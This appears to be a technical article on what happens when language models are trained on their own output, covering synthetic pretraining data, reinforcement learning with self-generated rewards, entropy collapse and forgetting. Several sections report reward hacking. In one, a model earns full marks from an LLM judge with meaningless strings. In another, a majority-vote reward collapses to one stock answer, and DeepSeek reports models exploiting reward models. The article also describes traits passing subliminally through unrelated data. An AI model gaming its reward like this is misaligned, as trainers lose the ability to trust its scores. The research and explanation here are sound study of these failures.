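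Qin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that bears more directly on the shortage of human text. They generated up to 150 questions from each of only 2,000 documents. Questions that recombined concepts kept improving the model up to the full 300,000, but the benefit levelled off when the researchers instead reworded questions taken from the documents. The training value of a human document can therefore depend on how a model uses it to generate new text.

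### Fixed, but rarely self-generated

These results refute the broad claim that model-written text is worse for pretraining than human-written text. Mixing rephrased text with human text has repeatedly produced better models than training on the same amount of web text, at least for small and medium-sized models. The narrower claim about closed loops could still be true, because these experiments differ from a closed loop in two ways.

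Most of these corpora are fixed once written. The loss identity applies to them as it does to human text, except that the target is a mixture of the human and model distributions. Suppose a rare word makes up 1% of human text, but a model trained on that text uses it only half as often. If the model writes 30% of a corpus and humans write the rest, the word's share in the target is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 0.85%. Training moves the student's rate to 0.85% and keeps it there.

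The second difference is that the text usually comes from a different model, almost always one with additional information to draw on. DatologyAI's smallest rephraser was about the same size as the student and came from the same model family, but it had already been trained on far more text and had a human document to rewrite. By contrast, the OLMo 2 models in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments got worse when they trained on text they had generated from an empty prompt or the opening of a document.

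Repetition over generations could still cause trouble. Suppose, in the rare-word example, that each student writes 30% of the next corpus and again uses the word half as often as it appeared in its training corpus. With 70% human text in every corpus, the word's share falls from 0.85% to 0.83% and settles at about 0.82%. Without any human text, it would halve every time and be below 0.1% after ten rounds. The modest loss in the first case depends on the 70% really being human, which becomes harder to guarantee as unplanned AI text spreads on the web.

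No experiment described here tested this over several generations of large models. Developers are producing large amounts of model-written text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a rephrased dataset of 486 billion tokens. Future models used for rephrasing will probably have been trained partly on text like this.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

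Average loss on human text can also miss changes in a model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues described one such case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher model, for example to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a student model on the resulting text, which contained only numbers, the student sometimes began to favour cats too, both when asked for its favourite animal and in its writing style.

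They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also demonstrated it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers reported it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. A filter that searches for mentions of cats can't prevent the effect, because the data contains no such mentions.

The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a starting model. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount δ. On any set of prompts, their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each parameter. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ. The dot product of this change with δ is

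δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

so the step moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. In learning to continue number sequences as the teacher does, the student may therefore also adopt part of the change that makes the teacher prefer cats. The calculation doesn't guarantee this, since the step may affect only parameters that have nothing to do with cats. It also treats the teacher's prompt as equivalent to a small change in its parameters. If the two models started from different parameters, δ is no longer small and the argument fails.

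Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices. If this is right, the effect may not occur when developers train all of a model's parameters, as they do in pretraining. The results from OpenAI's models can't settle the question, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

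Even if the effect is general, most synthetic pretraining corpora should carry little of this risk. Pretraining normally begins with random parameters, so the student and the generator don't share a starting model. This is true even of SynPro's 1.1-billion-parameter model, which has the same architecture as its generators. The risk is greater in later training, when a company uses one version of a model to write data for another version built on the same pretrained parameters. Avoiding text from other companies' models would not prevent this.

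## Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text. Usually, a language model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a reward score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The training text therefore changes as the model changes. In practice, whether the model deteriorates depends largely on where the reward comes from, so the simple claim that models get worse when trained on their own output doesn't always hold.

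### How a reward changes the update

When a model trains on its own unaltered samples, the average gradient is zero. A reward gives the samples different weights, so their contributions no longer cancel. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, write the average update for one question as

average of [r(y) − r̄] · ∂ ln p(y)/∂θ

Here y is an answer sampled from the model, r(y) is its reward, and r̄ is the model's average reward on that question. The difference r(y) − r̄ is called the advantage. If every answer gets the same reward, all advantages are zero and the model's weights don't change.

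Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model gives the right one 20% of the time. The right answer earns 1 and the wrong one 0, so r̄ is 0.2 and the advantages are +0.8 and −0.2. If training could adjust the two scores directly, the expected changes would be

right answer: 0.2 × 0.8 = +0.16

wrong answer: 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16

One step of this size raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 25.6%, and further steps raise it towards 100%. If a faulty scorer rewarded the wrong answer instead, the same kind of update would lower the right answer's probability towards zero.

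A reward can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1% and the model writes 16 answers, there is a 98% chance that all of them are wrong. They then earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

Developers can also discard the wrong answers and train on the rest in the ordinary way. For a single question, this moves the model in the same average direction as reinforcement learning, because subtracting the average reward r̄ reduces the noise in the update without changing its average. Results about filtered model output are therefore relevant to reinforcement learning too.

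### Rules and reference answers

The classic success is AlphaGo Zero (2017), a Go program from DeepMind that started with random play and learned only from games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The rules of Go determined who won each game, so training kept providing information that the network did not already have.

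DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did something similar with a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked solutions written by people. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 512 questions.
2. Fixed rules score the answers. In mathematics, a program compares the final result with a reference answer, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, checks that the reasoning stands between the required tags.
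3. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, for example, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. The 8,192 answers go into 16 batches, and each batch produces one update. A small penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaces with the latest model every 400 updates.

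Comparing answers within a group like this is called GRPO. Over 10,400 updates, the model trained on about 5.3 million of its own answers. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the trained model took the most common of 16 answers, its accuracy was 86.7%. The answers grew longer during training, and both their length and the accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit after 8,200 updates.

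This result contradicts the claim that training a model on its own output inevitably makes it worse. It does not show that a model can do without human data, because DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been pretrained and the reference answers did not come from the model.

The text also drifted in ways that the reward did not measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language when it trained its next model, DeepSeek-R1, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

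### Verifiers that make mistakes

Few tasks have a perfect checker. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good an imperfect one has to be. Let p be the share of a generator's answers that are wrong, φ the share of right answers that the verifier keeps, and ψ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. In a problem with two possible labels and unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers learns the truth if the right ones outnumber the wrong ones:

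(1 − p) · φ > p · ψ, which is the same as p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Suppose 60% of the answers are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 36 right and 18 wrong. The classifier learns the truth even though a third of its training labels are wrong, because the share of wrong answers before filtering is below the threshold of 75%. If the verifier instead keeps 60% of the wrong answers, it keeps 36 right and 36 wrong, and the threshold falls to 60%. If more than 60% of the original answers were then wrong, the classifier would learn the opposite of the truth.

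Feng and colleagues then trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, starting with 200,000 correct examples. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was this accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate with the highest probability was this accurate for only 19.2%. The model's probabilities therefore often failed to identify a good answer among the candidates.

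New models trained on this generator's unchecked output did worse than the generator, even with 10 million examples. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. Noisy checks also helped once the threshold 1/(1 + ψ/φ) exceeded about 0.65. Feng and colleagues call this close to the generator's error rate, but the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%. The theory may be too pessimistic here because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, while all the errors in a two-label problem agree.

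A more capable model is not always a better verifier. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and trained new models on selected ones. Selecting with a Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries than Llama-2, worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting by Llama-2's own probabilities produced a model that outperformed Llama-2. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger pool of news articles, which brought new information into the training data. The best method by far was to select summaries by comparing them with human-written ones. It kept only an eighth of the generated summaries, yet the resulting model did better than one trained on the full set of human summaries.

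These models trained on a fixed set of selected answers. In reinforcement learning, the model changes as the verifier scores its answers. If the verifier accepts some kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, so a value of ψ measured at the start can become much too low.

### Votes among the model's own answers

When no reference answers exist, the model's own answers can replace them. Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded every answer that agreed with it. They trained the model on three collections of problems and tested it on other competition problems.

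With two of the collections, MATH and past AIME problems, peak accuracy was about the same as with true answers. With DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell. The peak was 75% of the final performance with true answers, and training with true answers was still improving the model at that point.

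As accuracy collapsed, the reward computed from the model's own answers rose sharply. The model was writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward under the voting rule, because if a model always answers "1", then "1" always wins the vote. The penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak to prevent this.

The collapse did not require repeated problems. At 16 problems per step, 600 steps cover 9,600 problems, so the decline on DAPO began before the model had seen the whole set once. On MATH, performance collapsed after more than two passes. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. This brings in an outside signal but needs far fewer labels than training with labels would.

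*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer wins a vote among 32 samples only about one time in ten, so training mostly reinforces the wrong answer.

But a model trains on many questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this is why voting often works so well. All questions share the same parameters, and at practical batch sizes a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The combined effect of the errors therefore depends on whether errors from different questions point in the same direction. A hundred errors of length 1 add up to a length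 of about 10 if their directions are unrelated, but 100 if they all point the same way.

For five models, Wilson and colleagues calculated two updates from the same responses, one based on majority votes and the other on true answers. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. In the first batch for one 4-billion-parameter model, the most common answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the voting update made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

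They also deliberately corrupted true rewards. If each reward is flipped with probability 30%, a right answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.4, which makes the update smaller but doesn't change its direction. When they instead flipped 30% of the rewards using the same rule for every question, choosing the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer kept that direction.

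This fits both parts of Shafayat and colleagues' result. Early mistakes mostly differ from problem to problem and cancel out, while a stock answer is the same mistake on every problem. But Wilson and colleagues' comparison applies to individual updates, and training with true answers still ended with higher majority accuracy on new problems.

Other experiments suggest that whether majority voting works depends heavily on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed in some way under prolonged training with self-generated rewards. That model remained stable only with majority voting, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

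#### When the model also writes the questions

*R-Zero* (2025) also removes the human questions. Two copies of one base model train against each other. A Challenger writes questions, a Solver answers them, and majority votes decide which answers are labeled correct. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of those labels fell from 79% to 63%. For VisPlay, a similar system that works with images, it reports a fall from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

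R-Zero's questions also got worse. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero trains only on questions where between 30% and 80% of the answers agree. This filter is meant to select questions of moderate difficulty, but a badly posed question can produce the same level of disagreement. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter in round five were valid. The researchers also trained a model on 1,273 original questions and on the same set with the invalid ones repaired, and concluded that invalid questions contributed to the Solver's decline. The validity figures depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment, but their 37-point fall is too large to be sampling error.

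Performance has not declined in every such loop. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics after three rounds without external data. Average accuracy was still rising in round five, when it reached 56.6%. Five rounds may be too few to reveal a problem, though R-Zero's questions had clearly deteriorated by then.

A little human data may be enough to keep the model's labels useful. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from a small set of easy problems with known answers and lets the model label harder ones over three rounds. The model's labels became more accurate as the problems became harder. With known answers for 10% of the data, the method outperformed ordinary GRPO with known answers for all of it. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing human-written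 examples to the Challenger and mixing human questions into the Solver's training.

### A language model as the judge

Developers often use another language model as a judge to score essays, advice or the individual steps of a proof. The judge can stay fixed throughout training, so the Solver can't change the judge's standards. But neural networks respond unpredictably to text unlike anything in their training data, and reinforcement learning can lead a model to produce such text.

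In his interview with Patel, Karpathy described a model that was being trained with a language-model judge and suddenly began to earn perfect rewards on mathematics problems. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into meaningless strings of letters, but the judge gave them full marks. Adding these strings to the judge's training data as bad examples would fix that error, but Karpathy expects a new judge to have others. This is an anecdote without published measurements, but it shows that a fixed reward from a separate model can be unreliable.

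How likely this is depends partly on how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the standard formula for the best model under a penalty of strength β:

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the judge mistakenly gives a reward of 1 to a kind of nonsense that makes up one in 10,000 of the model's answers, and 0.5 to every other answer. With the penalty β set to 0.1, the nonsense grows to about 1.5% of the answers. Halving the penalty to 0.05 raises that to 69%.

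DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. It still needed one to train DeepSeek-R1 for general helpfulness, which no program can check. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that training with it for longer could lead the model to exploit it.

### What repeated selection converges to

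People also select model output without intending to train a model. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images end up in a public dataset. Future models may then train on the images people preferred.

They model this as a loop. In each round, the current model produces K samples, and a person picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the person's reward for that sample. The next model learns the distribution of the picked samples. If K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds, the result is the same as that of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. In the example with the judge, ten rounds would raise the share of nonsense to 1.5%, and twenty would raise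 it to 69%.

For any K, the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K · (variance of e^r)/(maximum of e^r)

The loop therefore improves fastest when the outputs differ most in quality. The variance eventually falls to zero, and only outputs with the highest reward remain.

Even a slight preference eventually removes variety. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and people shown one text in each style choose the first style 52.5% of the time. If the model trains each round on the texts people choose from random pairs of its own outputs, about 99% of its output is in the first style after 100 rounds. If half of each round's data instead comes from the original distribution, the first style's share settles at about 51%.

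*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to people with different tastes. It shows that a loop without reference data converges, but tiny changes in the reward can change the result. If people like two styles equally, both survive in their original proportions, but if the reward for one rises even slightly, that style eventually replaces the other.

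Mixing in a fixed reference distribution can remove this sensitivity. When people choose among K candidates, the proof requires a reference share of more than 1 − 1/K, or over half for two candidates and over three quarters for four. These shares are sufficient but may not be necessary. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop that starts from the reference distribution raises the average of e^r above its starting value, even if the reference share is small. Their proof that the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference distribution requires the same minimum share, 1 − 1/K.

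Both theories assume that no one manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested image generators trained repeatedly on their own output while an attacker manipulated the selection, and found that a limited amount of real data did not protect them.

### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, even when the rewards are correct. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many training runs without countermeasures, entropy fell sharply early on. The model then explored less, and its performance levelled off. They fitted the relationship

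R = −a · e^H + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the run. Performance can't exceed b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero. If a run starts with an entropy of 0.7 nats, for example, it has made 90% of its possible gain by the time entropy has fallen to 0.1. More computation then brings little improvement.

Some narrowing is desirable because wrong answers should become rarer, but the usual update also narrows the range of right answers. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and the model gives A 30% of the time, B 10% and a wrong answer 60%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.4, and a right answer exceeds it by 0.6. The expected change in A's score is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, while B's is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A gains more because the model samples it more often. The table shows the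 result after many small steps if training can adjust the scores directly.

| | A (right) | B (right) | Wrong | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.90 |
| 99% right, original balance of A and B kept | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.61 |
| 99% right, usual update | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.22 |

The model loses this variety because it learns from its own samples. If it trained instead on a fixed set of right answers, three quarters of them A and one quarter B, its scores would move towards those proportions.

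Cui and colleagues explain that entropy falls when training mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely. They measured this as the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its score, which stayed mostly positive throughout training. Their remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict updates on the tokens that contribute most to this covariance. The *Recipe* documentation for verl, a reinforcement-learning library, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

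Implementation choices also affect entropy. GRPO and similar methods clip each update, which limits further changes to a token's probability once it has moved too far from its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% is increased little beyond 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it even when rewards are random. Adjusting the two limits prevented entropy collapse in its experiments on mathematics.

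High entropy is not valuable in itself. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), one training run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy while its accuracy went up and down, and some runs with low entropy were improving. One run with Clip-Cov did well early but later collapsed to very short answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether entropy directly affects performance, given conflicting findings. A fall in entropy is still a useful warning, especially since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

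### When sampling and training software disagree

A different failure can end a run suddenly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns using tools. In four runs, training went well for a while, then the gradients exploded and the model collapsed. The standard fixes did not help. Even runs that used each batch of answers for only one update failed, so the researchers suspected the software.

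Developers usually generate answers with a program built for speed, such as vLLM, and calculate gradients with another. Both programs load the same parameters but do the arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The model therefore trains on samples from a distribution slightly different from its own.

Small differences between the two programs add up over long answers. Suppose their probabilities for each token of a 10,000-token answer differ by 1%. If the differences are randomly positive or negative, the probabilities of the whole answer typically differ by a factor of about 2.7. If the differences all have the same sign, the factor is about e¹⁰⁰.

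Developers can in principle correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of its two probabilities, but a few very large weights could dominate the update. Liu and colleagues instead propose ignoring answers whose ratio is too extreme. One version uses the average ratio per token, so that answers are not excluded just for being long. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted this version and that the vLLM developers made sampling and training agree bit for bit. Liu and colleagues have since limited the claims in their account to the runs that support them.

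This instability comes from the implementation. It would disappear if the two programs gave identical probabilities, even though the model would still be training on its own answers. Pretraining avoids this instability because it needs no sampling program.

### Starting before pretraining is complete

Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Karpathy told Patel that in an early project at OpenAI, he tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and earned rewards too rarely to learn. He now thinks the project came too early, because the agent first needed a useful representation of the world from pretraining.

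*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning is effective. The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a reward based on the final answer.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning gave better single-attempt accuracy than supervised training on correct solutions, and about the same as supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH problems, it improved results by 5 to 10 points, but they stayed below those from supervised training.

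Reinforcement learning also didn't always narrow the model's range. When it followed supervised training, accuracy on single attempts rose, but the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts fell slightly. Both improved when reinforcement learning started directly from a pretrained copy. The researchers suggest that a model that hasn't yet seen the solutions can still discover new ways to solve the problems.

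For the earliest copies, taken between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds brought large improvements and others none. The published figures for these copies come from the best of four seeds. In two runs from the 4-billion-token copy, rewards on the training problems rose almost identically. On new problems, one run improved clearly, while the other barely improved on single attempts and became less likely to find a right answer in 32 attempts.

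## Tasks where fixed data proved less stable

In some experiments, training on fixed data caused instability, and training on a model's own output reduced it. These experiments involved game-playing agents, simulated robots and the fine-tuning of language models, so their relevance to pretraining is debatable.

### Two agents, one stream of experience

A reinforcement-learning agent usually gathers its own data, so it is hard to tell whether it succeeds because of the data or because it gathered them itself. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) separated the two by training pairs of agents, one active and one passive, on 57 Atari video games. Each agent was a neural network that estimated how many points every possible action would eventually bring and usually took the action with the highest estimate. Only the active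 agent played during training, and both agents learned from the same batches of its experience in the same order. The passive agent had the same architecture but different random starting parameters, and it played only in tests.

The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that its partner learned well from. After 100 million steps of play, the two agents rated different actions highest in more than 75% of the situations in the data, on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew during training.

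In another version, the researchers trained one agent normally and then split it into two copies. One copy stopped learning but kept playing, while the other trained on the resulting data. Although the second copy already played well and its data came from the policy it started with, its scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

The researchers blame the passive agent's poor results on actions that rarely appear in the data. Suppose a game has six actions, and the active agent takes the action it rates highest except for 1% of the time, when it picks one at random. Each of the other actions then appears in only one example in 600. If a network overestimates such an action by 10 points, its average squared error rises by only 10²/600, or about 0.17, the same as adding an error of 0.4 points to every example. Training therefore does little to correct the overestimate, but an agent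 that acts on its highest estimate may choose the overrated action every time. An active agent would see the poor result and learn from it, whereas the passive agent chooses actions only in tests, and those results never enter its training data.

Targets that an algorithm builds from its own estimates, to which Brandfonbrener partly attributed similar failures, were not the main cause here. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, it stopped overestimating values relative to its partner, but the gap in scores closed only slightly. They also trained a split-off copy to predict the points that its frozen twin later scored, which is ordinary supervised learning with a fixed target. The copy's predictions fitted the data well, but its performance still collapsed when it acted on them.

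When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, its gap with the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50% the gap disappeared. Extra training on the active agent's data made the passive agent worse. More random exploration by the active agent helped, and a larger store of past experience slowed the decline, so more varied data can partly substitute for the passive agent's own experience. The researchers conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution", unless strong regularisation or built-in assumptions restrain the network.

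A fixed dataset can still make training more stable for an agent that also learns from its own experience. In *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*, Li, Ni and colleagues tested agents that trained first on a fixed dataset and then by interacting with their environment. They predicted that reusing the dataset would work better if the behaviour recorded in it scored well above the pretrained agent, and that protecting what the agent had learned would work better in the opposite case. The results matched this prediction in 45 of 63 settings and were the opposite in only 3.

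### Small errors in a copied policy

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's action in each situation, much as pretraining trains a model to predict the next token. Block, Zhang and colleagues studied it in simulated robots in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2024). For a two-legged walker, an expert network supplied 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each. To make the problem as easy as they could, the researchers used a deterministic expert and simulator, and gave the imitator the same kind of network as the expert.

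The imitator's error in predicting the expert's actions fell smoothly, even on recordings it had not trained on, but how well it walked varied widely, sometimes from one training update to the next. When the researchers slightly changed the parameters of a good version, the prediction error changed smoothly, but the reward jumped up and down.

The prediction error is measured only in situations that the expert reached. In use, the imitator's actions help determine which situations it faces next, so a small error can take it off the expert's path, and it must then act from there. If every step multiplies the deviation by 1.01, the deviation grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps, compared with about 147-fold for a multiplier of 1.005. A change in the parameters that barely affects single actions can therefore determine whether the walker stays upright. Block and colleagues construct a case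 in which the lost reward grows exponentially with the number of steps while the prediction error stays small.

The small changes come from training itself. Each update uses a random batch of examples, so the parameters keep moving around a good solution instead of settling on it. Fresh expert recordings at every update did not stop the swings, and neither did standard regularisation. Larger batches and an early cut in the learning rate did reduce them, but slowed training. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the parameters and use that average as the policy:

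new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current parameters

A one-parameter example adapted from the paper shows why averaging works. Suppose the best value is 0 and the policy fails whenever the parameter is more than 0.1 away from it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 1, the parameter varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the policy fails about 66% of the time. A running average of the parameter with γ = 0.001 has a standard deviation of only 0.022 because the random movements largely cancel, so a policy that uses the average almost never fails. Training can continue at the full learning rate.

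Averaging adds no data, so the fixed dataset was only part of the problem. The dataset contained none of the situations that only the imitator's mistakes would lead to. Other methods collect this missing data by asking the expert what to do in those situations, but the expert must be available during training.

A language model also acts on its own output when it writes. Block and colleagues trained models with 270 million parameters on TinyStories and had successive versions continue the same opening, always choosing the most probable token. In one example, nine consecutive versions wrote that a boy and his dog fought over a ball until his mother stepped in. In the next two versions, the boy and dog agreed to share it, and in the following two, the ball fell into a pit and a frog brought it back.

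These results are weaker evidence of instability than the walker's falls. The researchers measured how much the stories disagreed, not whether they got worse, and two very different stories can be equally good. Always choosing the most probable token also exaggerates small changes. If one of two tokens rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, the choice flips, but with random sampling the same change would alter only about one choice in 500. Averaging the parameters did lower the loss on held-out stories, but better prediction doesn't show that errors had compounded. Long calculations are probably more like the walker, because a wrong step can spoil everything after it.

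### Forgetting after pretraining

Fine-tuning a language model for a new task can damage abilities it already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model instruction following (the IFEval benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). Supervised fine-tuning used a fixed set of correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, while GRPO used the model's own current answers. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

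| Model and new task | Fixed answers: gain | Fixed answers: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

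Models wrote the answers in both methods, so this is not a comparison of human and model text. To limit forgetting, the text had to come from something close to the current model. When the researchers had a model write correct answers before training and then trained it on that fixed set, it also forgot a lot, even though it had written the answers itself. It forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

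Other studies found similar damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on fixed examples lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 points. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models learned a series of tasks with little forgetting when trained by reinforcement learning, but forgot heavily when trained by supervised fine-tuning instead.

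### Why a model's own answers might do less damage

Chen and colleagues start from the two directions of KL divergence. Training on fixed examples, as in pretraining, minimises KL(P ‖ Q), where P is the distribution of the examples and Q is the model's. The loss is high if the model gives low probability to anything in the examples. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimises the reverse, KL(Q ‖ P), where P is now the best policy under that penalty. The loss is high if the model writes things that P makes very unlikely, but low if it leaves out some of what P contains. This is called mode-seeking, because a model can do well by concentrating on one mode of P. It would suggest that reinforcement learning forgets more than training on fixed examples.

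In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve, training on fixed examples preserved more earlier knowledge than training on the model's own samples. The curve began over an "old" peak, which stood for that knowledge, and had to cover a "new" one. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with fixed examples and by 0.70 with its own samples.

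The result reversed when the model had two peaks, one already near the old knowledge and one some distance from the new task. Training on fixed examples stretched the second peak and drew probability away from the first, whose overlap fell by 0.12. A lower learning rate prevented this, but the model then failed to learn the new task. Training on the model's own samples moved the second peak to its target and left the first almost unchanged. Pretrained models presumably resemble this case more, since they have many abilities. However, when the new task was farther away, training on the model's own samples caused forgetting too.

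Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a related explanation. A task often has many acceptable answers, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on ones that are already likely under the model, while fixed examples may train it towards others. In the earlier question with two right answers, the model gives A 30% of the time, B 10% and a wrong answer 60%. The closest distribution with 99% right answers keeps A and B in their original proportions, at a KL divergence of 0.86 nats from the starting model. The usual reinforcement-learning update ends at 1.02 nats. Training on examples that always use B would take the model to about 2.23 nats, even though every example is right.

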